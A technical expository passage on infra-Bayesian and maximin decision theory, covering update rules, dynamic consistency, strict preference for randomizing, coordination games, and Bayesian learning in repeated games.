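If the set has a single member, with scale 1 and offset 0, h is an ordinary expected value and splits into two parts, E[Lf] + E[(1 − L)g]. The g term cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, leaving E[Lf]/P(L), which is Bayes' rule. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore what would have happened in other branches only because expected value is linear. A concave h generally doesn't split this way, so g stays in the formula.

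The formula fails if its denominator is 0. In that case nothing that happens inside the observed event can affect the agent's worst case. Bayes' rule fails in a similar way for events of probability 0.

### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if making an observation doesn't change how it ranks two policies that differ only in what they do after that observation. Infra-Bayesian agents have this property because two such policies have the same g. The update formula therefore subtracts the same number from their values and divides both by the same positive number, which preserves their order. Updating on one event and then on another also gives the same result as updating on both together, provided that g stays the same.

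Under expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent way to update, a result that *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) credits to Ghirardato. For maximin agents, however, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no rule for turning one credal set into another can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of its options.

The urn shows this. Suppose yellow pays 1/2, red pays nothing, and black pays a prize of 1, 1/2 or 0. Before the message, the prizes of 1 and 1/2 are equally good. Both have a lower expectation of 1/3, because Murphy fills the urn with whichever of black and yellow pays less, and the lower payoff is 1/2 in both cases. The prize of 0 has a lower expectation of 0.

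Now suppose that after the message the agent had an ordinary credal set in which the lowest probability of black is p. The three prizes would be worth p, p/2 and 0. The first two are equal only if p is 0, but then all three are equal, and the agent no longer cares whether it gets a prize on black. So no credal set can produce the whole ranking. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep it because its updated beliefs include an offset, which a credal set lacks.

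The idea of filling in the excluded cases is older than infra-Bayesianism. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler studied ways of updating without a unique prior. In one family of their rules, as Pires describes it, the agent fixes a single payoff for everything outside the observed event, then compares options by its original preferences with that payoff filled in. Kosoy has acknowledged that the infra-Bayesian rule is equivalent to theirs. The a-measures are a new way to represent the result.

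### What the rule costs

An infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs depend on what it wants and on what it would have done in situations it knows did not arise. In the urn example, suppose yellow pays t, where t is between 0 and 1. After the agent learns "not yellow", a bet of 1 on red is worth 1/(1 + 2t) and a bet of 1 on black is worth 2t/(1 + 2t).

| Payoff on yellow | Value of red | Value of black |
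|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The evidence is the same in every row. With no prize on yellow, the agent bets as if it were certain that the ball is red, but with a prize of 1 on yellow, it favours black by two to one. So we can't say how confident the agent is of red until we know what it would have won on yellow.

The same thing happens to the weights of whole hypotheses. An agent with a weighted prior updates each hypothesis separately, then multiplies its weight by the denominator of the formula, where a Bayesian would use the probability of the evidence. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that leaves the numbers of black and yellow balls open and one that says there are thirty of each. After "not yellow", the denominator for the second hypothesis is 2/3, the ordinary probability of the message. For the open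 hypothesis it is (1 + 2t)/3, where t is what yellow would have paid. After the weights are normalized, the open hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if yellow paid nothing, and rises to 3/5 if yellow paid 1. So the same message can raise or lower a hypothesis's weight, depending on a prize that the agent can no longer win.

Diffractor therefore suggests reading the denominator as how much the agent has at stake in the observed situation, rather than as a probability, except when g is 0. This is coherent, but very different from the usual view that we learn what the world is like from evidence and use our goals to decide what to do about it. Two agents could start with the same beliefs, see the same evidence, and end up with different beliefs because they have different goals. If an agent's goals changed, it would have to redo every update from its original beliefs. To update, an agent also has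 to know how well it would have done if something else had happened, which may take as much work as planning for every contingency in advance.

### Should a branch that did not happen count?

Many decision theorists accept a principle called consequentialism (unrelated to the moral theory of that name). As *Complexity Aversion* (2024) defines it, an agent's preferences after learning that an event has happened should not depend on what its options would have yielded if the event had not happened. Anyone who accepts both this and dynamic consistency has to be a Bayesian. A maximin agent therefore has to give up one of them, at least in problems like the urn, and infra-Bayesian agents give up consequentialism.

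A reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction argued against this with a variant of its example. The agent sees a fair coin land and calls heads or tails. It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it gets 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it calls; if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for calling tails and 0.1 for calling heads. Always calling tails has an expected payoff of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while calling what it sees has an expected payoff of 1 and 0.3. The maximin plan is therefore to always call tails.

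Now the coin lands heads. Calling heads will yield at least 0.1, while calling tails may yield nothing, so it seems the agent should call heads. It refuses only because of what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails, which was 0.5 in the first environment or 0.25 in the second.

Kosoy replied that one could object to Bayes' rule in the same way, by asking why present beliefs should answer to past ones when a prior is subjective. If an agent can make sure that its later selves act well by its present standards, it will want them to be dynamically consistent. Kosoy added that this matters particularly for learning algorithms, because the usual guarantees measure their performance relative to the prior. There are exceptions, such as an agent with reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning.

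Hanany and Klibanoff give a more practical reason to want consistency. Without it, an agent may refuse free information. In the urn with a prize of 1 on yellow, the prior-by-prior agent can hold "black or yellow", worth 2/3, if nobody tells it anything about the ball. If somebody is going to tell it whether the ball is yellow, it can foresee that it will switch to red and so end up with "red or yellow", worth 1/3. It would give up almost a third of the prize to avoid hearing the message. That looks like a defect whatever one's intuitions about what should count.

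Still, an agent can have good reasons to abandon a worst-case plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) considers researchers and officials who choose a rule before seeing any data. A drug regulator may publish its criteria for approval and then, because of what the trial showed, reject a drug that meets all of them. To judge whether to keep a worst-case rule after seeing the data, Lim and Park look for a "least favorable prior", a distribution that Murphy might pick and against which the rule is the best response. Following the rule then amounts to updating that distribution by Bayes' rule. Lim and Park suggest asking whether a sensible person who had seen the data could hold the updated distribution.

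Ellsberg's choices do badly on this test. With a prize of 1 on yellow, picking black is best only for someone who thinks black is at least as likely as red. With no prize on yellow, picking red is best only for someone who thinks the opposite. Either opinion is reasonable, but the prize on yellow is a strange reason to switch between them.

How much this matters depends on who is deciding. If a designer can fix an agent's whole policy at the start, and trusts the set of distributions, the designer has every reason to want the plan carried out. The update rule is then only a way of working out the plan's next step when the time comes. A person who never made a plan, or who has come to doubt the original set, has much less reason to care about branches that did not happen. (The same disagreement comes up even for ordinary Bayesians in problems with predictors, such as counterfactual mugging.)

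### Other ways to deal with the conflict

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proposed maximum-likelihood updating. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and applies Bayes' rule to those. "Not yellow" is most probable if the urn contains no yellow balls, so the agent concludes that black has probability 2/3 and red 1/3. If yellow pays 1, the agent still picks black, as planned. If yellow pays nothing, the agent had planned to pick red but now switches to black. Prior-by-prior updating instead breaks the plan when yellow pays 1 and keeps it when yellow pays nothing.

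The result is the last row of the table above, and this is not a coincidence. Pires reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler arrive at maximum likelihood by filling in the best possible prize for everything that did not happen. They thought this suited a pessimist, who assumes on hearing any news that all the alternatives would have been wonderful. An infra-Bayesian agent instead fills in what it would actually have received.

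In their own solution, Hanany and Klibanoff keep ordinary probabilities but require less consistency. The plan the agent chose must still be among the best available, but the ranking of the rejected options may change. The agent updates only some of its distributions, and which ones it updates depends on the plan and its alternatives. Their version of the urn swaps the roles of red and black and allows a narrower range of probabilities. With the colours named as they are here, red still has probability 1/3, and black initially has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Prior-by-prior updating on "not yellow" then gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. Their most cautious consistent agent keeps the range from 1/2 to 4/7 if yellow paid nothing, and the range from 4/9 to 1/2 if yellow paid 1.

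The agent can't settle on a probability of 1/2 for red in both cases if we add a third option that pays 19/36 on either red or black. Its original plans don't change, but to keep to them it now needs a probability for red of at least 19/36 in one case and at most 17/36 in the other. So even with ordinary probabilities, what the agent believes after the message has to depend on what yellow would have paid.

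In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted which sets of priors are allowed. In Gilboa and Marinacci's summary, a set is "rectangular" if combining any of its probabilities for the next observation with any of its probabilities for what comes afterwards gives a prior that is also in the set. For rectangular sets, prior-by-prior updating is dynamically consistent, and maximum-likelihood updating gives the same result.

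The set of probabilities for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular, because more yellow balls mean fewer black ones. To make it rectangular, we would have to let the probability of yellow and the probability of black given "not yellow" each range from 0 to 2/3 independently. If both are 2/3, red has probability 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Over this larger set, "black or yellow" has a lower expectation of 0 and "red or yellow" has one of 1/3, so the agent plans from the beginning to pick red. It never reverses its plan, but it no longer has the preferences that the original set was meant to explain.

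*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) works out which beliefs would justify a prior-by-prior agent's behaviour if the agent were planning everything in advance. It finds that these beliefs can form a larger set than the one the agent started with. The paper then examines whether this enlargement changes the agent's original preferences, which it does in the urn example.

Finally, an agent can accept that it will change its mind and plan around it. Marciano Siniscalchi studied this "consistent planning" for agents with imprecise beliefs. In the urn with a prize of 1 on yellow, such an agent foresees that it will pick red after the message, so it values its position at 1/3. It would pay to commit to black in advance.

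Lim and Park develop this idea for statistics. Their decision maker assigns probabilities to the possible data and may use any method once the data are in, including assuming the worst among the possibilities the data leave open. Working backwards from those later choices gives a rule the decision maker will want to follow. They argue that people often know what results to expect even when they have no prior over the underlying causes. A development economist, for example, may know how studies of cash transfers usually turn out. But the method needs those probabilities, and in Ellsberg's urn problem the agent has none for the first thing it will learn, whether the ball is yellow.

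## When worst-case reasoning makes randomizing strictly better

A maximin agent can have what expected utility never provides, a strict reason to toss a coin. Take matching pennies again, where the agent gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and suppose it knows nothing about its opponent. Its credal set then lets q, the probability that the opponent shows heads, be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent shows heads with probability p, the coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is a straight line in q, so its minimum is at one end. At q = 1 it equals p, and at q = 0 it equals 1 − p. The lower expectation of the mixture is therefore

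min(p, 1 − p).

Heads and tails are each worth 0, the fair coin is worth 1/2, and no other bias does as well.

The same thing happens beyond this game, because a minimum of linear functions is concave. Suppose Murphy picks the worst distribution for a mixture of two actions. Each action does at least as well under that distribution as under its own worst one, so the mixture is worth at least the weighted average of the actions' separate values. It is worth strictly more unless the same distribution is worst for both actions. Icard's argument against randomizing relies on the opposite inequality, so it doesn't apply here.

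In *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013), Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace the example to a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In 1961 Raiffa used it to argue against Ellsberg. If you dislike betting on an urn with unknown proportions of black and white balls, you can toss a coin to choose the colour, and your chance of winning is then 1/2 whatever the urn contains. David Schmeidler later made the preference for such hedges into an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options should like an even mixture of them at least as much.

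### How ignorant does the agent have to be?

Not very. The table gives lower expectations in matching pennies for several ranges of q.

| Range of q | Heads | Tails | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The fair coin is the unique best choice whenever 1/2 lies strictly inside the range. If the agent favours heads, its payoff rises with q, so Murphy picks the lowest q in the range and the agent gets less than 1/2. If it favours tails, Murphy picks the highest q, and the agent again gets less than 1/2. If the whole range is above 1/2, as in the last row, the agent should show heads.

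A small change in the range for q can switch the agent from tossing a fair coin to always showing heads. It tosses the coin when the range is 0.49 to 0.9, and always shows heads when the range is 0.51 to 0.9. In the first case, the coin raises its guaranteed chance of winning by only 0.01, from 0.49 to 0.5, but the agent may give up much more than that. If q is really 0.7, the coin wins 50% of the time, while heads would have won 70% of the time.

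In games with more actions, partial knowledge of the opponent can lead to a less obvious mixture. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors for 1 if you win and −1 if you lose, and all you know is that your opponent plays rock at least 40% of the time. Always playing paper could lose 0.2 on average, because the opponent's other moves could all be scissors. The maximin strategy is to play paper two times in three and rock one time in three. This gains 2/3 on average against rock and loses 1/3 against either of the other moves. If r is the probability of rock, your expected payoff is r − 1/3, so you gain at least 1/15 on average however the opponent divides the other moves between paper and scissors, whereas no pure action guarantees a profit.

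The agent may also want to randomize only in some situations. Suppose someone writes two different numbers from {0, 1, 2} on two cards, and you see one card, chosen at random. You have to say whether its number is the larger. If you see a 0 or a 2, the answer is obvious. If you always say "larger" when you see a 1, the other person can write 1 and 2, and you will be right half the time. The same happens if you always say "smaller" and they write 0 and 1. If you toss a coin when you see a 1, you will be right at least three times in four, whichever numbers were written.

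### What Murphy can see

All these results assume that Murphy knows the agent's probabilities but not how the coin lands. If Murphy can respond to how the coin lands, randomizing no longer has an advantage. In matching pennies, Murphy shows the opposite of whatever the coin selects for the agent, so the agent never wins. More generally, Murphy picks a separate worst case for each action. The mixture's value is then only the weighted average of the actions' lower expectations, and some pure action does at least as well.

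Zollman points out the same limit in poker. A randomizing device helps against a player who can reconstruct your reasoning, but not against one who spots a "tell", a mannerism that reveals whether you are bluffing.

Infra-Bayesianism has a natural place for this distinction, because its policies are deterministic and any coin is part of the environment. Kosoy and Appel avoided built-in randomness partly because it assumes a supply of random bits that nothing else in the world can observe. (They also had a technical reason, to do with how they represent predictors.) "Show whatever the coin shows" is therefore a deterministic policy. How much it is worth depends on what the agent's hypothesis says about the coin:

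| Hypothesis about the coin | Lower expectation of "show whatever the coin shows" |
|---|---|
| Fair, and independent of the opponent's penny | 0.5 |
| Lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, and independent of the opponent's penny | 0.4 |
| Fair, but the opponent may respond to the result | 0 |

In the middle row, Murphy picks the coin's bias as well as the opponent's penny. The agent can get back to 0.5 if the bias is the same on every toss and the tosses are independent. It tosses twice, shows heads on heads-tails and tails on tails-heads, and starts again if the two tosses agree. This works because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely whatever the bias. No such method helps in the last row.

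So the maximin rule gives an infra-Bayesian agent a reason to randomize only if the agent also believes that something in its environment is random and hidden from its opponent. An agent that is completely ignorant about everything, including coins, gains nothing by flipping one.

### Wanting to toss again

Zollman's objection to maximin mixing is the most direct, and concerns what happens after the coin lands. A traveller can book a flight with a short or a long layover. The probability of a delay is between 0.2 and 0.7. The short layover is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. Zollman leaves the other values open, so let the long layover be worth 0.3 without a delay and 0.8 with one. The lower expectations are 0.3 for the short layover, 0.4 for the long one and 0.475 for a fair coin between them.

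The traveller therefore asks a friend to toss a coin and book accordingly. The friend books the short layover and says so. If nothing else has changed, the traveller now holds a booking worth 0.3, and would rather toss the coin again or have booked the long layover from the start. The traveller would also have preferred not to hear the result. Zollman reports that several defenders of imprecise probabilities reject the maximin rule for broadly these reasons.

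The problem is worse in matching pennies, where the coin toss gives no information about the opponent, so prior-by-prior updating leaves q anywhere between 0 and 1. Showing heads is then worth 0 in the worst case, while tossing again is worth 1/2. The same is true after every toss, so an agent that always does what looks best at the time never shows its penny.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this because it accounts for the branch where the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent planned to show whatever the coin shows, and the coin lands heads. The heads branch keeps its weight of 1/2, and the offset is (1 − q)/2, the agent's expected winnings from showing tails in the tails branch. Before renormalizing, the agent's options are worth the following.

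| After the coin lands heads | Value for a given q | Worst q | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show heads | q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 | any | 1/2 |
| Toss again and obey | 1/4 + (1 − q)/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Show tails | (1 − q)/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1 − q | 1 | 0 |

So the agent shows heads, as planned, and does not want to toss again. An opponent who tends to show tails is bad for the agent now that the coin has landed heads, but the agent would have done well against that opponent if the coin had landed tails. Murphy has to choose one q for both branches, and showing heads makes every q equally good.

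### What the reply costs

Renormalizing doubles the three values, to 1, 1/2 and 0. After the coin lands heads, the agent values showing heads as if the opponent were certain to show heads. Had the coin landed tails, it would have acted as if the opponent were certain to show tails, even though it knows that the coin is unrelated to the opponent's penny.

Suppose an agent is averse to ambiguity (economists' term for Knightian uncertainty), always follows through on its best plan, and never changes its preferences because of an independent coin. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) proves that such an agent must be a Bayesian. An agent that strictly gains from mixing therefore has to break its plans or let an independent coin change its preferences.

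This also explains a result that seems to contradict the infra-Bayesian one. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, show that dynamically consistent individuals are indifferent to a coin tossed before the uncertainty resolves, though they may strictly prefer one tossed afterwards. Infra-Bayesian agents are dynamically consistent, yet they can strictly prefer either. The results presumably differ because they make different assumptions about whether the toss can change preferences. If heads and tails are still worth 0 each after the toss, a consistent agent can't have valued the toss at more than 0. Battigalli and colleagues point out that the order makes no difference to an agent that commits in advance, because the agent can't change the action that the coin selects.

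Bade's other main result concerns what an observer would see. If an agent can randomize and always follows through, then whatever it chooses in a given problem, some Bayesian could have chosen too. In matching pennies, that Bayesian believes q is exactly 1/2. The Bayesian is indifferent between all mixtures, so this doesn't give the Bayesian a reason to toss a fair coin, but nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. (The matching Bayesian may need different beliefs in different problems.)

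An agent that can randomize may therefore stop showing Ellsberg's preferences. Suppose a maximin agent can bet on black, bet on yellow, or take a lottery that pays 0.9 with probability 1/2. A correct bet pays 1, and the agent knows nothing about the proportions of black and yellow in the urn. Each bet has a lower expectation of 0 and the lottery is worth 0.45, so without a coin the agent takes the lottery, which no Bayesian would do. With a coin, it can toss to choose the colour and get an expected 0.5. If it follows through on the toss, it will choose this over the lottery, and its behaviour will no longer show a dislike of unknown odds.

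Bade proposes that agents should follow through on plans that depend on real information but should not let a coin change their preferences. Such an agent takes the lottery, because it foresees that it would not obey the coin. In matching pennies with q between 0.4 and 0.9, it would refuse to show tails if the coin selected tails, since tails is worth 0.1 and heads 0.4. It therefore shows heads for certain and gives up the guarantee of 0.5. Bade's agent behaves more like a person, but it loses most of the benefit of mixing. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict.

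People seem closer to Zollman's traveller than to an infra-Bayesian agent. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked subjects to choose in a version of Ellsberg's three-colour problem before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-averse subjects violated either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that choices shouldn't depend on branches that did not happen. They were more likely to keep consequentialism, which infra-Bayesian agents give up, than dynamic consistency.

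Calford (2020), in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, uses a number δ from 0 to 1, taken from work by Kota Saito, to measure how much a player thinks mixing protects them. At δ = 1 a mixture is worth its full lower expectation, at δ = 0 it is worth only the average of its parts' lower expectations, and in between it is worth a weighted average of the two. A fair coin in matching pennies is worth δ/2.

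Calford applies this to an experiment in which one action paid 1 if the opponent chose X, another paid 1 if the opponent chose Y, and a third paid 4/11 for certain. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two pays 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does, so nobody with δ above 8/11 should take the safe action. Yet 28% of subjects took it. In a different experiment by David Kelsey and Sara le Roux, 30% chose an action that was worse than a mixture for anyone with δ above 4/5. These subjects may have doubted that a coin would protect them, or may not have thought of tossing one.

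A person can answer Zollman in practice by making the toss binding. The friend with the coin could book a flight that can't be changed, and tell the traveller which one it is only when they need to know. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need this arrangement, because its update rule has the same effect.

### Is it the equilibrium mixture?

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a maximin mix is also an equilibrium strategy if the agent is completely ignorant about its opponent, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. (Matching pennies counts as zero-sum because the two payoffs always add up to 1.) Even if the agent is less ignorant, its equilibrium strategy is still among the best for the worst case as long as the credal set includes the opponent's equilibrium strategy, because the agent then can't guarantee more than the equilibrium value.

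Zollman gives the example of the poker player Annie Duke, who faced Erik Seidel, an opponent who knew her game well. Whenever Duke adapted, Seidel adapted faster. She eventually stopped trying to outguess him, chose a strategy that limited her largest possible loss, and won.

Outside zero-sum games the coincidence ends. Take the lopsided version of matching pennies, in which a match on heads pays the agent 2 instead of 1. The agent's equilibrium strategy is still to show heads half the time. A maximin agent that knows nothing about its opponent instead maximizes

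min(2p, 1 − p),

and shows heads one time in three. This guarantees 2/3, whatever the opponent does.

The equilibrium mixture is also worth 2/3, but only if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy of showing heads one time in three. Against an opponent who always shows tails, it is worth only 1/2. So the agent loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent by playing the maximin mixture instead, and it no longer has to trust that the opponent will play the equilibrium strategy.

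But the maximin mixture isn't part of an equilibrium. If the opponent learned that the agent shows heads only a third of the time, it would always show heads. The agent would still get 2/3 from its mixture, but it could get 2 by always showing heads, so the mixture makes sense only while the agent doesn't know what the opponent is doing.

Maximin avoids one oddity of equilibrium mixtures, that a player's own payoffs don't affect their own probabilities. Under maximin, the agent's payoffs completely determine its probabilities. Doubling the prize on heads makes the agent show heads less often, which may be surprising. With a larger prize, a smaller probability of heads is enough to cover the case in which the opponent shows heads, so the agent can put more probability on tails.

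As before, whether the agent should mix depends on what it knows about the opponent. Heads is better when q is above 1/3, and tails when q is below 1/3. The agent strictly prefers its mixture when 1/3 lies strictly inside the range of q. Otherwise, some pure action does at least as well.

### One-shot coordination

In games where the players want to cooperate, the maximin rule does much worse. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. If both choose stag, each gets 3. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the other does. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are equilibria.

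A hunter who knows nothing about the other gets a lower expectation of 0 from stag and 1 from hare, so maximin picks hare. Mixing doesn't help, because hare still yields 1 in the worst case for stag, which leaves nothing to hedge. A hunter who chooses stag with probability p has a lower expectation of 1 − p. Two maximin hunters therefore end up in the equilibrium that is worse for both. A hunter would choose stag only if every distribution in the credal set gave the other a probability of more than 1/3 of choosing stag.

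The result is harder to defend in HiLo, where matching on left pays each player 2 and matching on right pays 1. It seems obvious that both should go left, but a player who knows nothing about the other again maximizes the worst-case expected payoff, min(2p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of going left. The maximum is at p = 1/3, so two such players end up in the game's inefficient mixed equilibrium, which is worth only 2/3 to each.

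The formula is the same as in the lopsided version of matching pennies because the agent's payoffs are the same, even though the other player wants to mismatch in that game and wants exactly what the agent wants in this one. A completely ignorant maximin agent therefore plays both games identically. It can take the other player's interests into account only if they narrow its credal set, and the maximin rule doesn't specify how they should.

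Battle of the sexes adds a disagreement about which equilibrium is better. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a film. If both go to the concert, the concert-lover gets 2 and the film-lover gets 1. If both go to the film, the concert-lover gets 1 and the film-lover gets 2. If they go to different places, each gets 0.

Each friend once more maximizes min(2p, 1 − p), where p is now the probability of going to their own favourite. So each goes to their favourite only a third of the time. They both end up at the concert with probability 2/9 and both at the film with probability 2/9, and each gets

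2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3.

Each friend would do better in either pure equilibrium, since even the one they like less gives them 1. The game's mixed equilibrium also gives each friend 2/3, but in it they go to their favourites two thirds of the time. Under maximin they go to their favourites only one third of the time, which isn't an equilibrium. If the concert-lover knew that the film-lover would come to the concert two times in three, going to the concert would have an expected payoff of 4/3, and going to the film only 1/3.

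If both friends could see the same coin, and went to the concert on heads and the film on tails, they would always meet, and each would get 3/2 on average. But a friend who knows nothing about the other can't count on this. In the worst case, the other uses the coin to do the opposite every time, and following it is worth 0. Seeing the same coin therefore helps only a friend who already has reason to think the other will follow it, whereas a coin helps in matching pennies because the opponent can't see it.

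### Equilibrium when beliefs are sets

Economists have tried to combine sets of beliefs with equilibrium, which would rule out some of the ignorance behind these results. But Nash equilibrium requires each player's conjecture about the other to be correct, and Loseto and Lucia (2023) note in *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* that this condition isn't well defined when a player has several beliefs at once.

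Peter Klibanoff's definition requires only that each player's set include the strategy the other is actually playing, and that each player do what is best by the maximin rule. This allows both players to be completely ignorant of each other's strategy. In the lopsided version of matching pennies, two such players can meet the definition when the agent shows heads a third of the time and the opponent half the time. Each set contains the other player's actual strategy, and each player's mixture is the best one given their set, although these strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium.

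Kin Chung Lo's stricter definition allows each player's set to contain only strategies that are best responses for the other player. This rules out complete ignorance in the same game. An ignorant agent would show heads a third of the time, and the opponent would have to expect that and so would always show heads. The agent's set could then contain only heads, so the agent wouldn't be ignorant.

In Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey's approach, players choose pure actions, so nobody hedges by randomizing. In a simple case, a player puts weight c on a forecast of the other player's action and allows for any action with the remaining weight. In the stag hunt, a hunter who forecasts stag values hunting stag at 3c, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium only if c is at least 1/3. Below that, only the hare equilibrium is left. Doubt can therefore select an equilibrium, but here it selects the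 worse one. In HiLo, a player who forecasts left values left at 2c and right at 0, and one who forecasts right values right at c and left at 0, so both equilibria survive for any c above 0 and doubt doesn't select between them.

None of these definitions solves the problem of choosing between equilibria. A single distribution is also a credal set, so each definition still allows every Nash equilibrium, and larger sets can add more. Bade finds that the definitions with dynamically consistent players who may mix, including Klibanoff's and Lo's, are also weak as theories of behaviour, because each equilibrium they allow is also an equilibrium of a version of the game with Bayesian players. Calford reaches a similar conclusion about which actions players can justify when everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. If players think a coin protects them fully, they can justify the same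 actions as under expected utility. The weaker they think the protection is, the more actions they can justify.

Loseto and Lucia keep Nash's condition by giving players several utility functions instead of several beliefs. In an example from Zollman, a traveller must choose between leaving early, which is good for a career, and leaving late, which is good for a family, and has no idea how to weigh the two. Each choice is worth 0 on its least favourable weighting, but a coin toss is worth 1/2 on every weighting, so worst-case reasoning favours the coin. In a game, a player like this can have a single, correct conjecture about the other player and still strictly prefer to mix. Loseto and Lucia show that there are "strict" mixed equilibria in which both players do. This gives players a reason to play their part in a mixed equilibrium, which expected utility could not. But Loseto and Lucia's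 coordination game can have several mixed equilibria, and the players still have to settle on one.

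## Repeated games: can such agents settle on an equilibrium?

Two players who meet repeatedly can learn about each other, so the ignorance that caused problems in the one-shot coordination games needn't last. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that ordinary Bayesians can learn to play an equilibrium in this setting. But their theorem has a condition that is very hard to meet, which was one of the reasons for developing infra-Bayesianism.

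In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat the same game forever. Each knows their own payoffs and sees every move. A strategy is now a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximizes expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less. The model also assumes a "grain of truth", which means that each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening in the actual game. Under these conditions, the players eventually predict each other accurately, and their behaviour comes as close as you like to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

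The condition is easy to meet if the players consider only a few strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells an example in which each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, such as defecting one round before the other probably will. Each player's beliefs therefore allow for what the other does.

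Even here, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two patient players will cooperate forever if each is almost sure that the other will never defect first, but they will defect at once if each expects an early defection. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the players' initial beliefs determine which one occurs.

### When beliefs leave out the truth

Beliefs that work are much harder to find in matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. The agent wants to match, so it shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often. The opponent shows the opposite of whichever side the agent has shown more often. Suppose also that the agent starts as if it had already seen heads 1.5 times and tails once, and the opponent starts as if it had seen heads once and tails 1.5 times. The agent then shows heads 3 times, tails 7 times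 and heads 11 times, while the opponent's runs last 1, 5 and 9 rounds. Anyone who noticed these lengthening runs could win nearly every round, but neither player can, because each is certain that the other's tosses are independent.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that this problem is general. Suppose each player considers a set of strategies that stays the same if we swap the names of the actions. For any deterministic strategy the agent might follow in matching pennies, the opponent's set contains what Nachbar called an "evil twin", which shows the opposite side in every round. If the agent's beliefs allow it to learn any strategy in the opponent's set, it can learn to predict the twin. It would then want to change its own strategy, so that strategy was not a best reply to everything it considered possible. Mixed strategies don't help if, for each one, the set also contains a deterministic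 strategy that takes only actions the mixed strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. So the players' sets can't be broad, be learnable and contain good replies all at once. Nachbar's result covers many games, including battle of the sexes, but not those in which some action is always at least as good as the others.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result also uses the linearity argument. They add a small random amount to each payoff in a game like matching pennies and then keep the payoffs fixed. A Bayesian randomizes only if two actions are exactly equally good, which now has probability 0. So the players don't randomize, and they can't both predict each other and respond rationally, since one would then exploit the other. With probability 1, they never learn to predict each other and never reach an equilibrium. Small random payoff changes do support the mixed equilibrium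 in Harsanyi's purification, but there each player already knows how the other's payoffs determine their actions.

### Three Bayesian replies

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires agents to be able to learn too many strategies. In HiLo, the evil twin of a player who always goes left always goes right, so both get nothing. A rational opponent would not behave like that, so the agent doesn't need to be able to learn the twin's strategy. Norman proves that Bayesians approach equilibrium if they can learn whatever optimal play actually produces. This is possible in coordination games, for example if both players know that the other remembers only a certain number of past rounds and start with uniform beliefs over all such strategies. In matching pennies, however, the twin does exactly what a rational opponent would do. Norman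 concludes that equilibria in which players must mix over all their actions remain a problem.

Wyeth and colleagues go further by changing what players can compute. Two players who try to simulate each other never finish, because each simulation contains another. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about such players without simulating them. A player can ask whether a given program will take a given action with probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p, answers no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

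This random answer avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will show heads with probability greater than 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it answers yes half the time, the program shows heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle has made no mistake.

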